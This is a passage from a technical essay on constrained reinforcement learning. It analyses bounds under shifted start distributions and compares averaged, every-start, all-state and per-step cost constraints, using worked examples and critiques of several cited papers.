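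Solving the problem again at β = 0.3 fixes this. It gives λ = 0 and a bound of 1 for every β, and the smaller of the two bounds is always exact. The worst place to compute a single bound is the kink at β = 1/2, where any λ from 0 to 1 solves the dual. If the solver returns λ = 1/2, the bound at β = 0.9 is 0.6, three times the true value.

The bound doesn't always reveal when the new problem is infeasible. In the hazard example, the dual solution for h = 0.1 gives a bound of (1 − 4h)/2. At h = 0.3 this is −0.1, and since rewards in that example are never negative, no policy can comply. But if the budget doesn't bind under μ₀, then λ is 0 and the bound is just the best reward without a budget, so it can't show that the new problem is infeasible.

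**Perturbation.** At a corner of the linear program, the positive unknowns solve a square linear system with μ on the right-hand side. As long as the same unknowns stay positive, the solution moves by at most a constant times the length of the change in μ. The constant comes from the inverse of the system's matrix. Multiplying this bound by the length of the reward vector bounds the change in reward. Tercan and Ozay derive a second bound from the dual solution and use the smaller of the two. Unlike duality, this method also gives a lower bound.

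The underlying result comes from *Conditioning of semidefinite programs* (Nayakkankuppam and Overton, 1999), which states it only for changes small enough that the same unknowns remain positive. Tercan and Ozay state it for changes of any size, which is too strong. When β falls from 0.51 to 0.49 in the left-right example, the combined solution of the program and its dual should move by less than 0.08 according to the formula, but λ alone drops from 1 to 0.

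The upper bound on reward still holds in this case, because it is never below the tangent that duality provides. The lower bound has no such guarantee. In the hazard example, it still gives a value at h = 0.3, where no policy is feasible.

**Concavity.** Let n be the number of states and m the largest probability in μ₁. If we add starts to μ₁ until every state has weight m, we get the uniform distribution multiplied by mn. Pooling starts never hurts, because the best reward is concave in μ, so

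mn × (best reward under uniform starts) ≥ (best reward under μ₁) + Σ (m − μ₁(s)) × (best reward from s alone).

Moving the sum to the other side gives an upper bound for μ₁. Concavity gives a lower bound, the μ₁-weighted average of the best reward from each state alone. But the method requires solving the problem for the uniform distribution and for each of the n states alone, and all of these problems have to be feasible. The method fails in the hazard example because no policy complies when every episode starts in H.

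The table compares the upper bounds for the left-right example. The duality and perturbation bounds start from the solution at β = 0.6.

| β | Best reward | Duality | Perturbation | Concavity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 1.4 | 2.41 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.34 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.60 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.41 | 1 |

As an upper bound, the perturbation bound is never tighter than the duality bound, so there is no reason to prefer it. The duality bound equals the old best reward plus Σ (μ₁(s) − μ₀(s)) W(s). The perturbation bound replaces this sum with a product of lengths, which can't be smaller. Tercan and Ozay write that the bounds are hard to compare analytically and compare them by experiment instead, but this argument is enough for these two.

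### Mapping where a policy is good enough

Because the duality bound is linear in μ, it can outline a region of start distributions in which a given policy complies and loses at most ε of reward. Each budget contributes one linear inequality, and the regret contributes another:

Σ μ(s) (W(s) − V_r(s)) + λd ≤ ε.

The regret never exceeds the bound, so every distribution in the region is safe in this sense, but the region may leave out other safe distributions.

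If the allowed regret is 0.1, the left-right policy tuned to β = 0.6 is certified for β from 0.54 to 0.6, because it complies for β up to 0.6 and satisfies the regret inequality for β of at least 0.54. Its regret also stays within 0.1 for every β from 0 to 0.3, where L starts are too rare for its excess caution to add much regret, but the certificate does not cover this interval. No single set of linear inequalities could describe both intervals, since there is a gap between them, but the dual solution with λ = 0 certifies the interval from 0 to 0.3.

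An operator may instead have a set of possible start distributions and want the largest regret over all of them. The regret can be largest between the extreme points of the set, so checking only those can miss it. The same left-right policy has no regret at β = 0 or β = 0.6, but its regret is 1/6 at β = 0.5. The best reward is concave in the start distribution, while the policy's own reward is linear. Replacing the best reward with the duality bound makes both linear, so checking the extreme points gives a valid upper bound on the regret over the whole set. Tercan and Ozay also give a version for sets with too many extreme points to list, such as a separate range for each state's probability. It needs only one more linear program.

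### How close the bounds come in larger problems

Tercan and Ozay generated 100 problems, each with 100 states, three actions and two constraints. They drew the transition probabilities, rewards and constraint values at random and removed half of the possible transitions. They solved each problem for a uniform start distribution, then compared the bounds with the true best reward under 150 other start distributions, grouped by total-variation distance from uniform.

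The next experiment does the same for a pendulum at the surface of a body of water. The reward is highest when the pendulum is upright and still. One constraint limits the time it spends under water, where buoyancy offsets half of gravity, and the other limits energy, measured by the square of the torque. Dividing angle and speed into 50 intervals each gives 2,500 states, and the actions are seven levels of torque. The table shows the median gap between the bound and the true value, as a percentage of the true value.

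| Problem and bound | Distance 0.25–0.5 | Distance 0.5–0.75 | Distance 0.75–1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, duality | 0.014 | 0.048 | 0.297 |
| Random, perturbation | 1.988 | 3.692 | 9.108 |
| Random, concavity | 9.006 | 18.703 | 61.241 |
| Pendulum, duality | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Pendulum, perturbation | 0.123 | 0.254 | 0.342 |

They didn't compute the concavity bound for the pendulum, which would have meant solving 2,501 constrained problems.

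The duality bound's median error is very small, even for start distributions that have almost no overlap with the original. The random problems are probably an easy test, because an action can lead to about half of all states, so the start state soon has little effect. But the bound was even closer for the pendulum, which moves only to nearby positions in one step. A small median error doesn't rule out large errors in particular cases. In the left-right example, the bound is 40% too high at β = 0.3, a distance of only 0.3 from where it was computed.

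The next experiment compares three pendulum policies, optimised for starts near the top, starts near the bottom and uniform starts. Tercan and Ozay drew 100 random start distributions and counted how often each policy satisfied both constraints with a regret of at most 0.01.

| Policy optimised for | Share certified by the duality bound | True share |
|---|---|---|
| Starts near the top | 0.26 | 0.33 |
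| Starts near the bottom | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Uniform starts | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The certificate misses few good distributions. It took 0.03 seconds, while finding the true shares took about 16 minutes because each distribution required a new solution.

The low scores have different causes. As described earlier, the policy for upright starts usually exceeds the torque budget, while the policy for starts near the bottom complies more widely but is too cautious. Its caution loses a little reward almost everywhere, and a limit of 0.01 is strict when the penalty for a single step can reach 16. Someone who cares mainly about the budget would therefore do better to count compliance alone than to read the cautious policy's score of 0.01 as a sign of danger.

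The score of 0.51 is also somewhat suspect, because a binding budget could produce it whatever the pendulum was like. If the budget binds under uniform starts, the policy optimised for them has an average cost of exactly d. Random start distributions scattered evenly around the uniform one then push the cost above d about half the time, which gives a score near one half. This suggests that even a small reserve in the budget could make the policy comply much more often.

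Finally, Tercan and Ozay took three of the distributions for which the upright policy had failed the test and bounded its maximum regret over all mixtures of them. Duality gave an upper bound of 0.29, and solving sampled mixtures gave a lower bound of 0.24. The calculation assumes that the policy satisfies the constraints for every mixture, so these bounds measure only lost reward, not constraint violations.

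### When the cost values are wrong

All these bounds assume that only the start distribution changes. If the transition probabilities also change, the cost values V_c(s) change too, and reweighting the old values gives the wrong expected cost. Tercan and Ozay leave this case to future work.

In practice, the dynamics often change along with the start state. An insulin controller given a new patient faces a different starting blood sugar level and a body that reacts differently. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses diabetes control as its test case, notes that methods that block unsafe actions at runtime often have formal guarantees only for fixed dynamics. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites safety violations on unseen simulated patients as evidence that a policy can meet its constraint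 in training and violate it after deployment. Its method adjusts a trained policy's action probabilities using the remaining budget and a learned estimate of future cost. That estimate is fixed before deployment, so it can also be wrong for a new patient.

Even with fixed dynamics, a learned system has only estimates of V_c. These are least reliable for rare starts, which a shift can make more common. At h = 0.1, about ten of every hundred recorded episodes in the hazard example begin in H. If the operator underestimates the cost value of H by 1, the predicted average is too low by 0.1 at h = 0.1 and by 0.2 at h = 0.2, so the error grows as starts in H become more common.

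There may be no usable estimate for start states that never occurred in training. *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) studies states that combine familiar objects in new ways and finds that a neural network's value predictions for them are highly unreliable. The paper distinguishes this from a shift that only changes how often known states occur. More varied training data can help with that kind of shift, but exploration can't supply data on states that the training environment never produces.

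A known maximum cost per step, c, still gives a crude bound. No cost value can exceed c/(1 − γ), so if a share w of episodes begins in unknown states, those episodes add at most wc/(1 − γ) to the average. With γ = 0.99 and c = 1, if 1% of episodes begin in unknown states, they can use up a budget of 1 by themselves.

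## Requiring the budget to hold from every start state

The reserves and bounds described so far depend on an estimate of how much the start distribution μ may change. An operator without such an estimate can require a policy that stays within its budget under every start distribution. There are infinitely many start distributions, but it is enough to check the budget once for each possible start state.

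A fixed policy stays within the budget d under every start distribution μ exactly when it meets the every-start constraint, V_c(s) ≤ d for each possible start state s. Its average cost is Σ μ(s) V_c(s), which can't exceed the highest cost value among those states. The worst start distribution begins every episode in the state with the highest cost value, making the average cost equal to that value.

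When the budget must hold from every start state, whether a policy complies depends only on which states have positive probability under μ, not on how large those probabilities are. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) impose their constraint on exactly these states in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*. A rare start state therefore counts as much as a common one. Suppose one episode in a thousand begins in H in the hazard example. Under the averaged constraint, the best reward is 0.498, just below the 0.5 achievable without H. Under the every-start constraint, no policy is feasible, because starting in H exceeds the budget under any policy.

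The two constraints coincide if the budget is 0 and costs are never negative, since an average of non-negative numbers is 0 only if every number with positive weight is 0. Zhang and colleagues call their formulation a more rigorous definition of safety than the averaged one. One version of it assigns a cost of 1 to each unsafe step and sets the limit to 0. With finitely many start states, an averaged constraint with the same cost and limit would permit the same policies.

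### Which start states are feasible

A start state is feasible if some policy meets the budget from it. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, call the set of all such states the feasible region. Each policy also has its own feasible region, the set of states from which it meets the budget, which is a subset of the general one.

Their example is a car approaching a fixed obstacle. It can brake at no more than 5 m/s², so at speed v it needs at least v²/10 metres to stop, or 10 metres at 10 m/s. (A figure caption in the paper reverses this inequality, but the appendix has it right.) At 10 m/s, a start 8 metres away is infeasible because the car will hit the obstacle under any policy. A start 12 metres away is feasible, but a policy that brakes at half strength needs 20 metres and crashes from there.

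*The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) also separates the feasibility of a state from that of a policy, using the example of a car that can brake at 10 m/s². The car stops from 10 m/s in 5 metres, so the start at 8 metres is feasible for it. Better brakes would enlarge the region of feasible states, but better training can only bring the region where a given policy is feasible closer to that limit.

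Ma and colleagues trained a braking policy under an averaged constraint, with starts spread evenly over the feasible region. They then tested the policy from a 100 × 100 grid of starts, and the crash-free starts matched the feasible region poorly. The form of the constraint may explain part of the mismatch. According to the appendix, the constraint requires the distance to the obstacle to be non-negative at each of ten predicted steps, and the training method averages that distance over starts. A start from which the car stops 4 metres short can therefore offset one from which it runs 3 metres past the obstacle. If the constraint had counted crashes and allowed none, safe starts could not have offset crashes, and any remaining crashes would have come from imperfect training.

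They also object that an averaged constraint leaves the safety of a specific state "almost random". But the optimal policy uses its budget where each unit of cost earns the most reward, so the start states that go over budget tend to be those where riskier behavior earns more reward.

With a single cost, the feasible region is the set of states whose lowest cost value is at most d, so it can be found by minimising the cost alone. For the car, this means braking as hard as possible, which is how Yang and colleagues calculate the boundary in their version. With the delivery robot's budget of 3, the depot is feasible, but the gate isn't, because its lowest cost value is 8.

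### When one policy can serve every start

If every possible start state is feasible, each has a policy that meets the budget from that state. These policies may differ, but the every-start constraint requires a single policy that meets the budget from every start state.

With a single cost, one memoryless policy can meet the budget from every feasible start state, because the cost-minimising policy has the lowest possible cost value from every state.

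With two costs, a memoryless policy may not be enough. Suppose a robot has undiscounted budgets of 1 unit of energy and 1 unit of noise. From start A, it reaches a corridor after using 0.6 units of energy. From start B, it reaches the same corridor after making 0.6 units of noise. It can cross the corridor either by using 1 unit of energy or by making 1 unit of noise. Let q be the probability that it crosses by using energy.

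| Start | Expected energy | Expected noise | Values of q that comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 + q | 1 − q | at most 0.4 |
| B | q | 1.6 − q | at least 0.6 |
| A or B, equally likely | 0.3 + q | 1.3 − q | from 0.3 to 0.7 |

Each start is feasible, and so is the even mixture, but no single q complies from both A and B. If a share w of episodes begins in A, the compliant values of q run from 0.6(1 − w) to 1 − 0.6w. This interval is always 0.4 wide, so every start distribution has compliant memoryless policies. But as w rises from 0 to 1, the interval moves from [0.6, 1] to [0, 0.4], so no single q complies for every w. The policy with q = 1/2 complies for w between 1/6 and 5/6. To make it comply from both starts, the designer would have to raise both budgets to 1.1.

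A policy that remembers where the episode began, the kind Tercan and Ozay suggest, solves the problem. After A it makes noise, for totals of 0.6 energy and 1 noise, and after B it uses energy, for totals of 1 energy and 0.6 noise. In general, such a policy stores one compliant policy for each start state and follows the matching one until the episode ends.

### What memory of the start adds to reward

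Even with a single cost, where a memoryless policy is enough for feasibility, such a policy may earn less reward than one that remembers the start state. Suppose the delivery robot has a budget of 1 and reaches a corridor from either the depot or the gate. In the corridor, going fast brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and going slow brings neither. At the gate, the robot can also accept an extra job, with reward 0.8 and cost 0.5, before it enters the corridor.

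Let p be the probability of accepting the job and q the probability of going fast. The constraint from the depot allows any q, while the constraint from the gate requires 0.5p + q ≤ 1. A memoryless policy has to use the same q after both starts. If a share w of episodes begins at the gate, its average reward is 0.8wp + q, and using the whole budget from the gate turns this into

1 + p(0.8w − 0.5).

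The best memoryless policy therefore refuses the job when w is below 5/8 and accepts it when w is above 5/8. The best compliant memoryless policy depends on the weights in μ even though the set of compliant policies doesn't, so no memoryless policy is uniformly optimal.

A policy that remembers the start can always go fast after starting at the depot, for a reward of 1. After starting at the gate, it can accept the job and go fast half the time, for a reward of 1.3. These are the best rewards the robot can get from each start, so the policy is optimal for every w. At w = 1/2 it earns 1.15, compared with 1 for the best memoryless policy.

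This kind of uniform optimality holds in general. The every-start constraint has a separate inequality for each start state, and a policy with memory can choose its behaviour after each start independently. The problem therefore splits into one constrained problem per start state. For any one start, a memoryless policy can match the reward and cost of any other policy, as shown earlier using visit counts, so the agent only has to remember its start state.

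### One solution per start

Tercan and Ozay describe this approach as intractable for large state spaces. Their 2,500-state pendulum problem took roughly 10 seconds to solve for each start distribution, so solving it with every state as a start would take about seven hours. That is practical to do once, especially since the problems are independent and can run in parallel. The resulting policy needs 6.25 million entries, one for each pair of start state and current state. If the state had four quantities instead of two, each divided into 50 intervals, there would be 6.25 million states and about 39 trillion pairs.

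If the best policy without a budget has a cost value of at most d from a start state, it is also the best policy for that start with the budget. If the lowest possible cost value from a start exceeds d, no policy meets the budget there. Solving two ordinary MDPs, one maximizing reward and the other minimizing cost, identifies both groups, so only the remaining starts need a constrained solution.

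For a single cost, the Lagrange multiplier λ further reduces the computation. Solving the ordinary MDP with reward r − λc at a given λ gives its best value V_λ(s) for every start s at once. The best reward from s within the budget is the smallest value of V_λ(s) + λd over all λ ≥ 0. An operator can therefore solve the MDP for a hundred values of λ and reuse the results for all 2,500 starts. For each start where the budget binds, the operator picks two neighbouring solutions, one with an expected cost from s above d and one with an expected cost below d. Choosing between them at random at the beginning of the episode, with suitable probabilities, brings the expected cost to exactly d. The reward is close to the best possible if the values of λ are close together.

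### The price in reward

In the left-right example with γ = 0 and β = 0.6, the best policy under the averaged constraint moves from L with probability 2/3 and earns 0.8. Under the every-start constraint, credits from R starts can't offset moves from L, so the agent must always stay and earns only 0.4.

The loss is largest at β = 1/2, where the averaged constraint allows a reward of 1 and the every-start constraint allows 0.5. It shrinks towards 0 as β approaches 0 or 1, because a policy can shift little of the budget between start states when nearly all episodes begin in the same one.

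Multipliers show where the loss comes from. With an averaged budget, one λ applies to all starts, and the best reward is the smallest value over λ of

Σ μ(s) (V_λ(s) + λd).

With the every-start constraint and a policy that remembers its start, each start s has its own λ, chosen to minimize V_λ(s) + λd. Compared with using one λ for all starts, this can lower the average of V_λ(s) + λd over starts but never raise it. In the left-right example, a shared λ of 1 gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, while separate multipliers, 1 for L and 0 for R, give 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. The every-start constraint and the constraint on average cost allow the same reward exactly when a single λ is best for every start, for instance when the budget doesn't bind from any start.

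This comparison uses the same d in both constraints, but a designer can choose a different d for each. The policy that moves from L with probability 2/3 has a cost value of 2/3 from L and −1 from R, so it meets a budget of 2/3 from every start state. A limit that was reasonable for an average over episodes may be too tight for the worst start state, so a designer who changes the form of the constraint should also reconsider d.

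### Exempting starts that cannot comply

The every-start constraint has no solution if even one start is infeasible, and infeasible starts are common in practice. For example, a car may start too close to an obstacle for any controller to avoid it. Ma and colleagues therefore apply the constraint only to feasible starts and call a policy feasible if it meets the budget from all of them.

With this exemption, the every-start rule can be less strict than the averaged one. In the hazard example, the exemption has the same effect as leaving the unavoidable cost of H out of the budget. The agent may go fast from S with probability 1/2, which at h = 0.1 gives an average cost of 1.3, above the budget of 1.

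| Example | Best reward, averaged | Best reward, every start | Best reward, every feasible start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-right, β = 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Hazard, h = 0.1 | 0.3 | none complies | 0.45 |
| Hazard, h = 0.3 | none complies | none complies | 0.35 |

In the last row the average cost is 1.9, nearly twice the budget.

The exemption also removes any limit on cost from exempt starts. The hazard example doesn't show this because the agent has no choice in H. The delivery robot does have a choice at the gate, where its cost value could be as low as 8. With a budget of 3 the gate is exempt, so the constraint as defined would permit a cost value of 15 there, or 1,000 if that earned more reward. If the lowest achievable value were 3, the robot would have to achieve it, but if that value rose even slightly above 3, the constraint would no longer limit the robot's cost from the gate.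 Ma and colleagues say that their algorithm finds the safest possible policy for infeasible states, but their definition of a feasible policy doesn't require this.

A designer can instead give each start its own limit, the larger of d and the lowest cost value achievable from that start. The robot would then have a limit of 3 from the depot and 8 from the gate. With a single cost, the cost-minimising policy always meets these limits, so the problem is feasible from every start. *Approximate Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming with Uniform Feasibility and Optimality* similarly sets the limit at each state to the cost value of a chosen reference policy, so at least that policy meets the limits.

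Such limits don't guarantee that the averaged budget holds. If one start in ten is at the gate, they allow an average cost of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 8 = 3.5, which is over the budget. A designer who cares about the total as well as the individual starts has to impose the averaged constraint too. For the robot, that would mean reducing the depot's cost value to about 2.4 whenever the gate's is 8.

### A theorem that points the other way

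Ma and colleagues state two theorems that compare the constraints. Under Theorem 8, if all possible start states are feasible, any policy that meets the every-start constraint also meets the averaged one, because an average of cost values no greater than d is also no greater than d.

The best reward under the every-start constraint can't exceed the best reward under the averaged constraint, because the averaged constraint permits all the same policies and possibly others. This holds whatever the shape of the reward or cost, and whether or not policies use memory.

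Theorem 9 gives the reverse inequality, that the best reward under the every-start constraint is *at least* as high as under the averaged one. It requires the feasible starts and the policies to each form a convex set, the reward value to be concave in the start and the policy, and the cost value to be convex in them. The conclusion about reward also requires that, from each start, some policy keeps the cost strictly below the budget. Every start is then feasible, so Theorem 8 applies too, and both theorems can hold only if the two best rewards are equal.

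The optimal rewards under the averaged and every-start constraints can differ, as a one-step problem with a continuous range of starts shows. The left-right example doesn't show this because its two separate states don't form a convex set. Suppose the start s is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the policy chooses a single number a between 0 and 1 to use from every start. The reward is a, the cost is a + s, and the budget is 1.5. Reward and cost are linear, so they satisfy the assumptions about concavity and convexity, and a = 0 keeps the cost strictly below the budget from every start. The average cost is a + 0.5, so the averaged constraint allows a = 1 and a reward of 1. The every-start constraint must also hold at s = 1, which limits both a and the reward to at most 0.5, so Theorem 9 is false as stated.

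The proof relies on an incorrect lemma about minimising a jointly convex function over one of its variables. The lemma says the minimum is concave in the other variable, but the standard result is that it is convex. This error reverses a later inequality, so the proof wrongly requires the best reward from the average start to be no larger than the average of the best rewards from each start. In the example, the average start is 0.5, from which the best reward is 1. If the policy may choose a different a for each start, the best reward from s is 1 up to s = 0.5 and 1.5 − s above that, which averages 0.875, less than 1.

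Another step assumes that a sufficiently flexible policy can do as well from each start as if that start were the only one. This is true if the policy remembers where it began, but generally not if it is memoryless and different starts lead to the same later states, as in the corridor examples. Correcting this step doesn't help the theorem, because sharing a policy between starts can only reduce the every-start reward further.

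Using a separate multiplier for each start state adds flexibility, but that flexibility works against the reward. The dual problem minimizes an upper bound on reward over the multipliers, and a single multiplier is the special case in which all the separate ones are equal, so letting them differ can lower the bound but never raise it. Ma and colleagues, who concede that their assumptions may be strong, argue instead that the added flexibility leads to better policies.

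In the hazard example, the paper's rule gives a higher reward than the averaged constraint (0.45 against 0.3), but only because it exempts H, which the averaged constraint still counts. The slack condition in Theorem 9 excludes this case. In the paper's tests, the every-start method got higher reward than the averaged methods on three walking tasks and lower reward on two obstacle-avoidance tasks. Trained policies can fall short of the optimum under either constraint, so the walking results are compatible with Theorem 8 and do not establish Theorem 9.

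## Constraining the cost value at every state, or every step

The every-start constraint still averages over everything that happens after the start. Suppose the delivery robot always starts at the depot and runs into a crowd on one trip in ten. Its expected cost is 5 once it is in the crowd and 0 on other trips, so its cost value from the depot is 0.5. The policy satisfies the every-start constraint with a budget of 1, even though its cost value in the crowd is 5. An all-state constraint would rule the policy out because it also applies to states reached mid-episode. A per-step constraint would prohibit entering any unsafe state.

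Papers use "state-wise" for more than one of these constraints. Ma and colleagues use it for the every-start constraint, limited to feasible starts, while Zhang and colleagues use it for the per-step constraint. *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications* constrains all the states an agent can reach and calls this "uniformly constrained".

### Which rule implies which

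The all-state constraint implies the every-start constraint, because every start state is a state. To compare the per-step constraint with the other two, let a step cost 1 in an unsafe state and 0 in any other state. A policy that never enters an unsafe state then has a cost value of 0 from every state it can reach, which is within any budget.

| Rule | Requirement | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
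| Every-start | cost value at most d from each possible start | the averaged constraint |
| All-state | cost value at most d from every state | the every-start constraint |
| Per-step | no unsafe state at any step | the all-state constraint, in the states the policy can reach |

The reverse implications need further assumptions. Suppose that costs are never negative and that an agent with a memoryless policy starts in s and is in s′ after t steps with probability p. The cost value of s then includes γ^t p V_c(s′), so if V_c(s) is at most d,

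V_c(s′) ≤ d/(γ^t p).

Without discounting, a budget of 1 at the depot therefore allows a cost value of up to 10 in the crowd. But if d is 0, the bound is 0 however small p is. With non-negative costs and a budget of 0, the every-start and all-state constraints are therefore equivalent on the states the policy can reach. If the cost also counts unsafe steps, both are equivalent to the per-step constraint on those states.

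If costs can be negative, meeting a budget of 0 at the start state doesn't guarantee that later states meet it too. For example, if an episode begins with a cost of −1 and continues with a certain cost of 1, the undiscounted cost value is 0 at the start and 1 in the next state. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven forms of constraint and note that their theoretical results depend on costs not being negative.

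One of the seven constraints limits the *expected* cost at each step. Unlike the per-step constraint, it averages over start states, so a policy can satisfy it while being unsafe at every step from a rare start state.

### A budget that renews itself

When the budget is positive, an all-state constraint limits the expected future cost from each state but ignores the cost already incurred. Suppose a robot works in shifts. Each shift costs 0.5, and after each one there is an even chance of another. The cost value V at the start of a shift satisfies V = 0.5 + 0.5V, so V = 1, and the robot meets a budget of 1 in every state. But an episode of six shifts costs 3, and one episode in 32 lasts at least that long. At the start of the sixth shift, the robot has already accumulated a cost of 2.5, yet it still meets the constraint because its cost value is still 1.

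The expected total from the start is only 1, because most episodes are short. An agent that re-plans with a fresh budget can exceed the budget even in expectation. Suppose it faces ten tasks, one per step, each with a cost of 1, and earlier tasks give slightly more reward. With a budget of 1, the best plan is to do the current task and skip the rest. If the agent re-plans this way at every step, it does all ten tasks at a total cost of 10. Each plan meets the budget, but the agent's actual behaviour violates the all-state constraint.

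### A rule that never settles

Dynamic programming can improve the policy in an ordinary MDP one state at a time because a better action in one state never lowers the value of another. Under an all-state constraint, a change of action that uses spare budget in one state can push the cost value of an earlier state over its limit, or that of the same state if the agent may return to it.

In *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki give a two-state example in which the calculation never ends. They want a policy that maximises reward from every state while keeping the probability of ever failing at or below a threshold, and they require it to be deterministic and memoryless so that it is explainable.

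The states s₁ and s₂ lie in a row between a failure state on the left and a goal on the right. In s₁ the agent chooses L (left) or R (right), then moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.7 and the opposite direction with probability 0.3. In s₂ it has no choice, and it reaches the goal with probability 0.3 or returns to s₁ with probability 0.7. Every move has a reward of −1, so L has a higher expected return than R because it tends to end the episode sooner, by failing. The threshold is 0.85, which is unrealistically high for a safety limit but makes the problem easy to see.

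If the agent always chooses L, its probability of failure from s₁ satisfies

f_L = 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 × f_L, so f_L = 0.89.

If it always chooses R,

f_R = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 × f_R, so f_R = 0.59.

Policy iteration, a standard form of dynamic programming, evaluates an action as if the agent took it once and then followed the current policy. If the current policy is R, the estimated risk of L is 0.7 + 0.21 × 0.59 = 0.82. This is under the threshold, so the agent switches to L. But it now chooses L every time it returns to s₁, so the actual risk is 0.89.

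| Current policy | Estimated risk of L | Estimated risk of R | Next policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.82 | 0.59 | L |
| L | 0.89 | 0.73 | R |

The two rows alternate forever, as they do for any threshold between 0.82 and 0.89. The size of that gap is the probability of returning to s₁ after L (0.21) times the difference between f_L and f_R (0.30). Always choosing R is the right answer among deterministic memoryless policies, but the update rule moves away from it every time.

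An agent with memory could choose L on its first visit to s₁ and R on any later visit. Its risk would be 0.82 on the first visit and 0.59 after a return, so it would stay under the threshold throughout. With a discount factor of 0.95, it would earn −1.85, compared with −2.99 for always choosing R. The estimate of 0.82 is therefore correct for this policy, which Lee and colleagues don't allow.

Lee and colleagues warn that this instability is easy to overlook because it can look like ordinary noise with suitable learning settings. They also tested a larger grid with a cliff, where the agent moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.5 and in a random direction otherwise. For a wide range of thresholds around 0.8, ordinary value iteration did not converge, and its estimate of the policy's risk was below the threshold when the true risk was above it.

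### Recursive constraints

The simplest remedy is to require each action to pass every earlier test as well as the current one. Once L has failed at 0.89, the agent can't go back to it, so the policy stays at R from the third iteration on.

This works if every estimate is accurate. But most learning methods update the policy long before then, and the initial values are often random. One bad early estimate could rule out a good action permanently. Lee and colleagues therefore order the tests by horizon instead of by iteration. They begin with the probability of failing within one step, which doesn't depend on the policy, and pick the action with the most reward among those that pass. They use the resulting policy to estimate the risk over two steps, then repeat this for longer horizons, each time requiring an action to pass at every horizon so far.

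In the example, the estimated risk of L is 0.70 over one or two steps, 0.847 over three or four, and 0.88 over five. L passes the first four tests and fails the fifth, leaving only R. In general, the set of permitted actions can only shrink, and since there are finitely many actions, it must eventually stop changing. From then on, the agent is solving an ordinary MDP. On the cliff grid, this method converged without violations.

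The method is conservative because it estimates risk partly from earlier policies, which had fewer restrictions and so were typically riskier. It also never restores an action it has forbidden. Suppose we add a start state from which the agent can enter s₁ for a large reward, with a 10% chance of failing on the way. At a horizon of four steps, the current choice in s₁ is still L, so the estimated risk of entering is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.847 = 0.86, and the method forbids it. The final policy chooses R in s₁, which would lower the risk of entering to 0.63, but entering is already forbidden by then.

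The method also needs a model of the environment. Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki propose further algorithms for the same kind of problem in *Uniformly Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, again requiring a deterministic policy that meets a limit on risk in all states.

### Limits set by a reference policy

In *Approximate Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming with Uniform Feasibility and Optimality*, Hyeong Soo Chang avoids the oscillation by using the limits mentioned earlier, the cost values of a known reference policy. Chang looks for the deterministic memoryless policy with the most reward from one given start, among those whose cost value is within the limit in *every* state.

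Chang permits an action if taking it once and then following the reference policy costs no more than following the reference policy from the outset:

c(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_c(s′) ≤ V_c(s),

where V_c is the cost value of the reference policy. (Cost and reward may have different discount factors.) The agent can combine permitted actions freely. If it uses them for one step and then follows the reference policy, the cost doesn't rise. The same is true for two steps, for three, and in the limit for a policy that uses nothing else.

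The same rule would also resolve the example of L and R. With R as the reference policy, the limit in s₁ is 0.59 instead of 0.85, so L is rejected because its risk is 0.82, and the policy keeps R. With L as the reference, the limit is 0.89 and the policy keeps L. Because the test now compares an action's risk with the reference policy's own risk, an action can no longer pass when used once but fail when used repeatedly.

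Once the permitted actions are fixed, the problem is an ordinary MDP with a uniformly optimal policy. Chang also derives an equation linking these problems, in which the policy chosen at one step becomes the reference for the next, and proves that the equation has exactly one solution.

The solution gives only a lower bound on the best reward, because some policies within the limits use actions that fail the test. Suppose the discount factor for cost is 0.5, and the reference policy stops immediately in either state, at a cost of 1 in x and 2 in y. The limits are therefore 1 in x and 2 in y. The agent can also move from x to y at a cost of 1, then stop in y at no cost. The total cost from x would be 1, which is within the limit. But the test uses the reference policy's cost of 2 in y, so it calculates the cost of the move as 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, which exceeds the limit of 1 in x, and the move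 is forbidden.

A second pass can recover such policies. If stopping in y costs nothing and also earns the most reward there, the first pass selects it. The second pass uses this new policy as the reference, so moving from x to y costs 1, which is within the limit. Repeated passes never lower the reward from any state, but they may end at a suboptimal policy. Chang also gives a version that an agent can run while operating, which changes the action only in the agent's current state and keeps each new policy within the limits.

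To find better policies, Chang suggests letting the agent incur extra cost in each state, up to the state's unused budget multiplied by (1 − the discount factor), and states that every resulting policy stays within the original limits. This isn't true when the unused budget differs between states. After the first pass above, y has 2 unused, so the agent may incur 1 more there. If it moves from x to y and then stops at a cost of 1, the cost from x is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, which exceeds the limit of 1. A safe version would have to use the smallest unused budget in every state, which is 0 here.

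### Feasibility functions

The per-step constraint avoids these difficulties. A feasibility function F reduces its infinitely many checks, one for each future step, to a single check of the current state. F is at most 0 at a state exactly when the policy, starting there, will never enter an unsafe state.

The cost value is a feasibility function if unsafe steps cost 1 and others cost nothing. In a deterministic environment, where x′ is the state that follows x, it satisfies

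F(x) = c(x) + γF(x′).

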